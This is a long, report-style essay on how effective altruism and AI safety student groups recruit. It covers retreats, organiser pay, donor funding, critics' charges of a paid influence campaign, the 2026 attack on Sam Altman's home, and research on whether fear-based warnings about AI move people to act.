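Dave thinks the sequence sorts people by whether they accept the material in weeks four to six. Those who do stay on, while those who were moved by animals or global poverty conclude, perhaps wrongly, that there is no place for them. The members who stay run the next course, and over the years the club becomes what he calls a factory for people who care about existential risk. Hawking worried about losing a temperament and Dave about losing a range of opinions, but both attribute the change in the group mainly to who leaves.

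Some readers blamed the syllabus. One new organiser, who had come to EA through veganism, recalled a six-week course with a single week on longtermism, and thought that more of it at the start might have been frightening. Others defended heavier coverage as honest, since newcomers would soon see how many of the jobs EA organisations advertised were in AI and wonder why nobody had mentioned it. A member of CEA's staff pointed out that the standard curriculum already included readings on moral progress and on causes that EA might have overlooked, and guessed that most of the trouble came from how people treated one another. Someone who led CEA's online course agreed, saying that online students studied the same material but had no club to impress, and went on to work on climate change, biological risks and new charities as well as AI safety. This is one facilitator's impression, but it is the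 closest the discussion comes to comparing groups that used the same syllabus.

#### Two out of five

Dave's main evidence comes from a group of five students he taught. In the last week, he asked them which problem was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. The two who chose AI safety had never studied AI, and Dave concluded that something had probably gone wrong.

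Commenters were right to call this weak evidence. Three of the five resisted whatever pressure there was, and two people in a single class may have had good reasons. One reader asked whether students also need a background in climate science before worrying about the climate. Dave argues in the post that a mainstream cause needs less evidence, but this means deferring to society at large, which the reader did not think very reliable either. Another commenter suggested that a better test would be whether the two could explain their reasons in their own words or just repeated phrases they had heard.

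Dave then spent his time urging the two AI safety students to apply to conferences, the Global Challenges Project's workshops and the club's advanced courses. He never followed up with the other three. This is more telling because he is describing his own conduct, and it reflects badly on him. It is also a real organiser's example of the choice between Alice and Bob.

He also reports that people at the retreat and later events rewarded him for saying he cared about AI safety and never asked him why. Once he changed his mind, he says, the burden of proof fell on him. Experienced members partly disputed this, and several remembered senior people pressing them hard for reasons, even for views the senior people shared. One commenter suggested that both accounts could be true because older researchers do push back, but newcomers mostly meet student leaders and fellow students, who let familiar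 opinions pass. Another commenter had spoken to a student who said they "should" believe that AI safety came first but, when asked, ranked mental health first.

Dave also suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators sway people, and that those who become highly engaged do so mainly because their views were already close to EA's. If he is right, the course indoctrinates less than his caricature implies. It would still sort people by their existing views, which might well explain most of what he saw.

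#### MacAskill's reply

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, answered that he had felt the same social pressure, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own beliefs was that they might be very different if he had spent his time with different people. He thought this difficulty was inherent in any group that tries both to find out what is true and to change the world. To someone who expects the end of the world soon, a person who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful". Local groups make the problem worse because they want to succeed, and they can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

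MacAskill also said that leading researchers were often less certain than newcomers supposed. He mainly proposed that AI safety become its own movement, which would leave EA free to ask, without an expected answer, how to do the most good. One reader feared that separation would make both sides more uniform. Another asked whether the dominance of AI was a fault, since it would be right if the case for AI were strong enough. The best response was that Dave's complaint holds either way, because clubs presented themselves as a place to work out an open question and then steered members towards an answer.

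AI safety now has its own groups, retreats and funding body, Kairos. This largely removes the mislabelling, because a student who joins an AI safety group knows roughly what it is for. It does much less to reduce the pressure that MacAskill described. If anything, a group has more reason to regard a doubter as harmful when all its members expect catastrophe soon.

### The case for and against retreats

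Dave's harshest criticism is of retreats, which he says disable people's "epistemic immune system". He argues that a newcomer in a strange place, among people who seem to know one another, is unlikely to contradict the organisers. For five days, confident people make claims about a subject the newcomer knows little about, and the timetable leaves no time to read the other side because the purpose is to meet people and talk. In his account, the newcomer therefore trusts the speakers by default and goes home with a strong belief, which later reading has to dislodge when it might otherwise have helped to form it. Dave adds that friendships at retreats can come to depend on seeming useful to the cause. One commenter said that his description matched their own retreat almost disconcertingly, and that they had thought they were the only one.

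His own experience as a host weakens the charge. He ran a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, and by his account persuaded none of them to take EA seriously. He felt he had failed, and later considered his wish to convert them a mistake. The San Francisco retreat that converted him was full of people who already put AI safety first, whereas everyone he invited to his own was new. This suggests that isolation and a packed schedule matter less than the ratio of committed members to newcomers.

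The head of CEA's university groups team apologised in her reply, since Dave had attended one of the team's events. She called retreats "high-variance", meaning they can go very well or very badly. She argued in their favour that people rarely get several free days to think about large ideas, and that meeting someone who has changed careers makes the step feel possible. She rejected the view that retreats work mainly by disabling judgement. Her own first few were intense, and she often felt she didn't belong, but she valued them and was glad to have other friends to return to who could argue with her. She therefore recommended that everybody keep a community outside EA.

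Two other commenters disagreed about whether pressure is ever justified. One had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to open people to new ways of thinking. The commenter thought this inherently risky, but was impressed that the workshops taught only ways of thinking better. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk had to be reduced, yet the commenter never heard them discuss how to apply the techniques to AI safety. After learning that student retreats created the same atmosphere and then promoted a particular cause, the commenter doubted that the university programmes should continue in their current form. The other commenter thought that people often need some pressure to move from an ordinary life to one that takes ideas seriously, and that many who make the move are grateful. This commenter granted that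 some people make it because of social pressure, without thinking the ideas through, but thought they might still do valuable work. Dave would still prefer a smaller group that reasons well.

*Are we cooked?*, a Carnegie Mellon University student's diary from March 2026, describes a weekend retreat that AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard ran for people from college AI safety clubs and staff from AI companies, government and nonprofits. On the first day, a speaker from Anthropic asked everyone to write down the probability that AI would kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. On the second day, the student talked from 10 in the morning until 5 the next morning, and later fell ill. Many speakers expected superintelligence within two to six years, and only one of the second day's speakers was an academic.

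On the flight there, the student wrote down a list of opinions, including that the world would not end in five years and that people should not drop out of university. By the flight home, the student thought there were real reasons to expect AI to automate all research very soon. The student had also begun to question a long-held plan for an academic career, after other participants asked whether it would have enough impact. The student still intended to go to graduate school, still wanted strong regulation, and still thought that people at the workshop concentrated too much on extinction. The student felt "alone" for a couple of days afterwards, and learned that others who attend these workshops do too.

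The setting closely resembled Dave's retreat, with two days of near-constant talk about one subject and no time to check anything, but the outcome was milder. The student argued openly, including on the bus back, and left with a mixture of old and new views. The written list may have helped, since it let the student see which opinions had changed and ask why. Organizers would learn something about a workshop's effects if they asked everyone to make such a list beforehand and look at it again a month later.

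### Paying student organisers

Dave says he received an "outrageous amount of money" to run the Columbia club, and that a campus newspaper would have written an exposé if it had known. The money did not make him take the job more seriously, and he guessed that the same was true of other organisers, who were mostly from wealthy families. He proposed paying only those who needed it, or cutting pay to something like $15 an hour.

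Commenters supplied the pay figures. Open Philanthropy, which ran the main scheme, quoted full-time pay of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for undergraduates in the United States and £31,800 to £47,800 in Britain, with part-time pay reduced in proportion. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. On a full-time year of 2,000 hours, the American range comes to $22.50 to $40 an hour. A graduate of Haverford College remembered a campus job paying $9 or $10 an hour. The British range began slightly above the roughly £30,000 that a graduate could expect in a first job at a leading employer.

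Critics worried that high pay could attract students who want the money, and that a student club has few ways to assess its leaders or remove them. They also worried about sincere organisers. If organisers believe that promoting AI safety brings more funding than promoting other causes, they have a reason to promote it, and may come to believe in it more strongly to feel at ease with what they are doing. A former organiser at another university, who described an experience almost identical to Dave's, felt sure of getting money from CEA by lying about putting AI safety first, but chose not to ask. Nobody tested this, so it shows only what one organiser thought funders wanted.

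Others defended paying organisers. One organiser at least doubled the hours they spent on the club once paid, and stopped feeling guilty about neglecting other work. The head of CEA's university team had held several part-time jobs as a student, and pay let her spend that time on her group instead. She opted out in her last term, when she no longer needed the money. CEA had already changed its separate stipends so that organisers had to request them and received part of the money only at the end of the term, and it was considering ending them. Pathfinder, which offers stipends to graduate students, has since replaced Open Philanthropy's scheme.

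What funders reward may matter more than how much they pay. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), who managed CEA's grants to community builders from 2018 to 2021, writes that CEA decided on further funding mainly by looking at case studies of members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. This gave organisers a strong incentive to push members towards careers that CEA would recognise, whether or not those careers suited them. Many of the same organisers gave one-to-one career advice. hbesceli writes that students would do well to be wary of a university careers adviser who kept the job only by steering them into particular professions.

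This is some of the best evidence for Hawking's theory that targets distort recruiting, because it comes from the person who applied the target. It shows that the incentive existed, but not what effect it had. hbesceli says it is hard to tell what organisers did in response, and has the impression that the practice is still fairly common, but isn't certain.

### How typical was Columbia?

These accounts are weak evidence of how common the problems were, because people who leave a movement feeling betrayed have more reason to write than people who drift away or stay contentedly. Dave says his tone came out more aggressive than he intended, and that he knows other groups only through conversations with organisers at selective American universities. The organiser of a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of what he described, and suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as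 a more accurate title. But Waterloo's group ran no introductory course, paid nobody and wasn't trying to gain converts. It supported students' projects, such as a cheap air purifier. Dave blames the problems on features that the Waterloo group lacked, so its experience fits his explanation.

The accounts are more reliable about what people did. Dave and hbesceli describe their own decisions, and CEA's university team confirmed much of the general picture. Its head said the team had been tracking these concerns and that Dave was "certainly not alone". An earlier talk at a 2023 EA conference, published as *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, warned organisers that too much zeal drives away talented people and damages a group's reasoning.

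The team's head also said it tried to keep such groups from forming by having interviewers put several counterarguments to would-be organisers. Roughly the most common reason for turning a group down was that its organisers, like Bob, agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. The team told these applicants to read more and reapply. She said it made mistakes and sometimes knowingly admitted students who were still learning.

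Testimony cannot show what a student would have believed without the group. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, comes closer with a small survey from the group they founded at the University of British Columbia in 2024. Participants in their technical introductory course anonymously rated how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The average was 3.41 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 people at the last, while the median was 3.5 both times. Dropout alone could explain the small rise in the average. If the 16 were all among the original 22, the rise would disappear if the six who were missing had averaged about 2.7 at the start.

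Josh believed that AI had at least a one in ten chance of causing extinction within a decade. He had expected strong arguments to change many students' plans, and was confused when his participants didn't seem to share his urgency. His result supports Dave's suspicion that courses convert few people. It doesn't cover retreats, though, and the founders' own experience suggests that those can change people's plans. They decided to start the group after a three-day Global Challenges Project workshop, where they met organisers who made it look achievable.

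### AI safety groups in 2025 and 2026

Newer accounts from dedicated AI safety groups describe some of the same habits, often as good practice. The British Columbia group began by welcoming every concern about AI, including bias and deepfakes. Members who cared most about extinction were consistently outnumbered, and the group disagreed over what to discuss. Lucy and Josh advise founders who want to focus on catastrophe to start small, make large-scale risks part of the group's culture, and only then expand. This avoids the confusion about purpose that Dave complained of. It also means that everyone who joins later enters a group whose members already agree, which is roughly the setting in which Dave changed his mind.

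Deference has persisted among organisers too. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former head of Oxford's group admits to continuing the previous year's plan largely unexamined, feeling that "smarter people than me have figured this out". The writer later realised that few approaches had been tried. *Challenges for EA student group organizers* describes a hasty start at Berkeley. Aris became president of the EA club without warning at one o'clock on a Thursday morning, and by the end of that day had given up a position held for three years at a research journal and another held for two years in a laboratory.

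Georgia Tech's group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues advise other groups to deliberately identify promising people during the introductory course and invest heavily in them. Dave regretted doing much the same with his two AI safety students. The practice is easier to defend in a group that openly trains people for one field, provided organisers don't mistake quick agreement for ability.

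Short timelines make that mistake more tempting. According to *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do almost all remote jobs, so field-building is "on a deadline" and groups should allocate their resources accordingly. An organiser who accepts this has a reason to prefer students who are ready to start now over Alice, who may want a year of argument before she decides anything.

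## Why do outside critics call the recruiting a paid influence campaign?

Former members mostly complain about how recruiters behaved, while outside critics ask who paid the recruiters and what those funders wanted. Some accuse rich donors of paying to supply AI companies and government with students. Others compare the recruiting to religious recruiting, or say that people with political aims manufacture the alarm.

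### The donors' pipeline

The Washington Post made the best-documented case about money in July 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into building a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI. The money went to think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions, scholarships and a new fellowship for student organisers. Within a year and a half, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many led by students on that fellowship. The Post traced the plan to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, an Open Philanthropy executive, wrote that people gained little status or money by working on AI's risks. The foundation set out to find young people who would take jobs at leading companies and push for change from inside.

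Stanford was the main example. Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, an epidemiologist. The two used the money to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research and sponsors a student group. In 2018, they had begun developing a first-year class on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected its students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but soon found that some were more concerned that AI would destroy humanity.

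Gabriel Mukobi, then a student, announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in 2022 with a drawing of a tree. The soil was a broad group of students, and he would "funnel" the most promising through the roots and up the trunk. That September he emailed student mailing lists, promising free bubble tea and describing two possible futures, one without disease or poverty and one of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". He did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by the summer of 2023.

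Anyone who read that email knew that the group dealt with extinction, which the blandest publicity of the time didn't reveal, but students could not tell from it which movement the ideas came from. Mukobi's plan for professors is harder to defend. He wrote that because some people considered the field disreputable, the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Newcomers should hear from professors who know AI well and doubt the argument, though Stanford students could still find such professors in their own department.

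People in the movement responded to the report in an EA Forum discussion titled *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). Aaron Gertler, who worked at Open Philanthropy, accepted the half-billion figure as an eight-year total if it included spending that was only partly about AI. Less than 5 percent, or at most about $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The Post had also quoted a ceiling of $100,000 a year for a group's expenses. Gertler cited an American organiser's typical budget of $7,500, made up of $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat.

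Other readers disagreed about the tone. One found the article fair enough, while Jeff Kaufman thought its facts were accurate but its wording unsympathetic. He objected that the Post mentioned Karnofsky's family ties to Anthropic's founders alongside a blog post written before those ties were a conflict of interest. Nobody in the discussion disputed the main facts.

Funding has since grown. Coefficient Giving's $50 million over two years for Kairos is at least double what the funder spent on student activities in the eight years to 2023, although the money also covers Kairos's research fellowship. The $50 million is still a small share of the funder's budget, so Gertler's point about proportion holds.

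Donors to many causes pay for scholarships in the hope that recipients will reach influential jobs, and a large donation does not in itself wrong a student. The money affects how organisers treat students when the organisers' funding depends on where those students later work, as it did under the old grants for EA community builders. It also matters whether students know who is paying and why.

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, made a different objection, telling the Post that the movement had "hijacked" the conversation. She and other AI ethicists say it draws attention away from existing harms, such as biased algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. Open Philanthropy replied that biased algorithms and catastrophic failures both come from systems doing things their makers did not intend, and that some of the same safeguards may help with both. That is plausible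 for the field as a whole, but a club that persuades a student to spend her career on extinction risk has probably drawn her away from other work.

### "Recruit you to their religion"

The comparison with religion comes partly from academics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, said that until quite recently most academics had viewed people worried about existential risk with the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She was not describing any particular campus group. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said academics had written off people with this worry as "very fringe".

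Neither Transformer nor Krueger is a complete outsider. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and Krueger has posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. These ties make the criticism more credible, because an outlet has little to gain from embarrassing its funders.

Transformer's main complaint is that the field is a closed circle. A student could enter it and find work without anyone outside the circle examining her reasoning. She might read a curriculum compiled by an OpenAI employee, join a training programme funded by a small group of like-minded donors, and publish on LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, she must win "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. Someone who already knows her may then hire her, since one researcher who had recently vetted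 applicants said it is "so much easier" to take a person you know than to check a stranger. Many of her colleagues in London or the San Francisco Bay Area may also be her friends, housemates or partners.

People in AI safety have some reasonable grounds for staying out of academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. Close personal ties aren't unique to AI safety either, since academics also marry one another. But other reasons for avoiding academic venues are weaker. Researchers often told Krueger that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

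University departments have since become much more interested. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" that has no trouble attracting students. MATS received about twenty times as many applications as three years earlier, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. At Stanford, where students had been teaching one another, the computer science department planned a course led by a postdoctoral researcher. Some professors have followed the students. Saphra and a co-author joked about this in 2024, writing that students need advisers and funders need people to give grants to.

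Academics became less suspicious as AI improved, not because recruiters changed their approach to students. Much of the suspicion must therefore have been about how strange the warnings of catastrophe sounded. A resemblance to religious recruiting does not show whether the warnings are true, and people other than missionaries also seek converts to urgent causes.

The part of the charge that holds up is about the students themselves and has little to do with who pays. A student needs someone to test her ideas who won't lose a friend or a job by disagreeing with her, and a university can now provide that person more easily than it could in 2022. But she is less likely to use the opportunity if she expects AGI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around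 writing papers.

### Alarm and political money

David Sacks, until recently the White House official in charge of AI policy, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs (American political committees that can spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

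Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most campus groups through Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, another large AI safety donor. Both could be sincere about the danger and also own shares in a company that benefits from rules its competitors dislike. Anthropic answers that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries instead that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

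The critics have money at stake too. Sacks recently launched a super PAC. Wright (2026) pointed out in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation and candidates who support it. Coefficient Giving promised Kairos the same amount. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness in AI, thinks money on both sides has polarised policymakers and distracted them from civil rights.

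Sacks's explanation also fits the polls badly. If the campaigns had created the public's mood, we would expect people to worry most about extinction, but the Seismic Foundation found that they rank it below jobs. Company executives have done plenty to alarm people about jobs. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Gizmodo describes executives' own talk of catastrophe as partly a sales tactic.

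Marketing can exaggerate a danger, as the "murder" video did, but the people behind it may believe everything they say. A student who learns about the super PACs and the shareholdings will know who gains if she is persuaded, but not whether the local group lets her argue back.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The accusation became much more serious in April 2026. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

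In Villalobos (2026), *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent swore that surveillance video appeared to show Moreno-Gama at both Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters. The agent also swore that he hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair, and that guards heard him say he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers reported finding kerosene and a three-part document on him. According to the agent, he used the document to say that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, to list the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and to discuss "our impending extinction". State prosecutors say he planned the attack for weeks, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

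Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty on 5 May. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) announced two federal charges, one of which carries five to twenty years in prison. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. No public evidence shows that she knew of any plan.

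His lawyers mostly contest his state of mind and the seriousness of the charges. One of them called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The defence says he began seeing a psychiatrist in February and had acute psychosis in April. The judge who kept him in custody accepted that he might be seriously ill but considered him a danger to the public. According to the latest court report, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyers were not pursuing that option at that stage, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

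Moreno-Gama's known links to AI safety are online, and none involves a university group, course or retreat. He posted on a public chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes a post linked to him from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act." In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI counted 34 messages from him in about two years. It said that none explicitly called for violence, that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he had never held a role or attended an event. Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reports that Moreno-Gama also asked on the forum of another protest group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting when told that it would.

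Within days, people in the industry and the White House were blaming the warnings. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that spreading such ideas has consequences. He criticised both people who promise a life of leisure and "doomers" with a dark view of humanity. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping critics together as doomers, but softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and technology investor, told doomers to look at "what they have helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose newsletter opposes AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's posts and saw "a long radicalization process shaped by ‘AI existential risk’ rhetoric".

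If prosecutors are right about the document, the stated reason for the attack was fear of extinction. That does not show that the warnings caused it, since millions of people have heard them and one man, who may have been psychotic, stands accused. Wright argues that writers are not morally responsible for a crime nobody encouraged, but that some kinds of speech may still make such crimes more likely, and careful people should want to know which. He suspects that seeing rich men block regulation could have mattered as much as any book about extinction, though nobody can measure either influence in a single case.

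PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely because frightened people would otherwise act alone. The suspect had access to such a movement and allegedly acted anyway. But he took part only in its chat server, so his case is a poor test of the argument.

Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, gave the reply most relevant to students. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), he rejects blaming the AI safety community but grants that "arguments about stakes this high can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action", and calls for an active effort against radicalisation. Campus groups are better placed to make that effort than an open chat server, because a facilitator who sees the same few students every week has a fair chance of noticing when one becomes desperate.

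## Does talk of catastrophe move students to act?

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mainly to persuade people to stop smoking, drive carefully or accept a vaccine. They have found that fear quite often changes what people think and intend, but changes what they do less reliably. Critics and defenders of recruiting students with warnings of extinction often assume that such warnings have a stronger effect than these results suggest. Tests of warnings about AI are recent and nearly all use the general public, so applying their results to students takes some guesswork.

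### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people do. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defenses against such messages that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. Some people stop paying attention, some turn on the person delivering the message, and some avoid the subject afterwards by forgetting it or deciding that the danger is smaller than it sounded.

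Kim Witte, a communication researcher, later combined several older theories in the extended parallel process model, in which people make two judgements about a warning. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, a study of young people, they first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. People who find the threat trivial or remote ignore the message. Those who are alarmed go on to judge efficacy, meaning whether a response would work and whether they could carry it out.

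If people think the recommended action would work and that they can do it, they try to control the danger and follow the recommendation. If they don't, they try to control their fear instead, for instance by denying the threat or resenting the messenger. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, an experiment on stories that warn about heavy drinking, describes these responses as danger control and fear control. A more frightening message can therefore lead one person to act and another to deny the threat.

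Suppose an organiser at a club fair persuades the computer science student from the start of this report that AI may kill everyone within five years. If he adds that a free course starts on Tuesday, and that someone from her department now works on supervising AI systems, she has something she can do about it. If she learns only that paid programmes reject about nine applicants in ten, she may decide that the people at the stall are cranks. But she might also decide this because she found a flaw in their argument, and an organiser who puts every doubt down to fear will never learn whether she did.

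The model fits AI safety less neatly than it fits vaccination. A vaccine protects the person who has it, whereas a career in AI safety adds a little to an effort by thousands of people that may fail anyway. An honest recruiter can't promise that the effort will succeed, and the more certain he makes the catastrophe sound, the more pointless a student's help will seem. Short timelines make the danger seem closer, but they also suggest to a first-year student that it will arrive before she has learned enough to be useful. One viewer of AI in Context's first video came away feeling there was nothing to be done.

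### What health campaigns have learned

Witte and Allen, in an early meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that fear appeals can change behaviour, at least when people believe they can protect themselves. A larger meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015 was broadly favourable, concluding that fear appeals work particularly well on attitudes, intentions and behaviour under specific circumstances. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of vaccination messages that summarises both, adds that fear seems to work better when the message asks people to do something once rather than repeatedly.

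Recruiters ask students for both quick actions and long commitments. Applying to an introductory course takes 15 minutes, and emailing a politician takes less. A career in AI safety takes years of study, with rejections and possibly lower pay. If the health research carries over, warnings of catastrophe should be better at getting students to attend a first session than at getting them to become researchers.

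Some frightening messages backfire. The same paper describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, and the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Researchers have argued for decades over how common such failures are. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the most recent dispute, in which Kok and colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases and several other researchers published replies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

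Researchers seldom measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024, and finds that fear generally improved attitudes, intentions and the amount of information people looked for. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening element, and uptake was the same in both groups. One study can't settle the question, but the reviewers point out that fear had weaker effects the closer researchers came to measuring action.

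One reason, according to the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, is that emotions mostly teach people after the event. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* applies this view to road safety. A driver who gets a fright overtaking on a bend works out a rule, and remembering the fright helps her keep it. Nobody has had a near miss with extinction, so a student who hears a warning has no experience of her own to connect it to. This may be why the writer who helped make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* felt frightened only after the incident involving Hugging Face.

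Climate campaigning has more in common with AI safety, since no individual can avert the danger alone. *Tell don't ask*, by Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters, describes a randomised trial run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, using Facebook advertisements for local climate events in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that the advertisements reached more than 350,000 people, and that some used urgent, directive wording while others made a polite request. The trial compared tones, so it can't show whether fear helps, but it does suggest that organisers can be direct in telling students where to turn up.

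### Which warnings about AI move the public?

Making people more worried about AI is fairly easy. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those with statistics, because readers found them more vivid. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people reported more concern after reading an article that took about three minutes. Neither result shows that anyone acted on their concern.

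Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to test action as well. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its request for funding, it described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who campaign. It proposed to show different groups different harms and then see who would sign a petition or join a campaign. The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. A technology founder summarises the results in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong. Participants spent time reading about a harm, and the researchers scored how willing they were to act on it:

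| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Loss of jobs | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores probably show relative strength, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. However, the founder doesn't break the signatures down by harm. The founder also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Harm that was already happening and concern for other people also helped turn worry into action.

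If the finding about anger holds up, frightening people about AI is a poor way to get them to sign something, and campaigners who want signatures will be tempted to make people angry instead. Gallup found anger about AI rising among young Americans, which campaigners could draw on. But anger at a company, though a reason to protest against it, isn't obviously a reason to spend four years learning how neural networks work.

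As evidence from outside the trial, the founder notes that about 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The founder also says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, but researchers at the Seismic Foundation, whose survey is the source for this figure, have described such concern as steady at around 60 percent. The post is a useful guide to the trial but not a substitute for Social Change Lab's own figures.

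Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, almost certainly had this trial in mind when he wrote *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He describes a large study by a British group he doesn't name, in which warnings of extinction largely failed and warnings about warfare and the environment did better. He credits the AI Panic blog, and Reletter's *AI PANIC* page lists a post from that blog about a study called "Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?". Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI.

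Ng is right that a test of this kind measures only what moves people, not whether a harm is likely or serious. This limit also applies to university groups. An organiser who advertised the environmental harm of data centres because it scored 100, and then taught a course on extinction, would mislead students about what they had joined.

#### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test the Seismic Foundation ran in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. The 1,063 participants compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so participants could not rate everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by children's safety and weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and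 existential risk came last.

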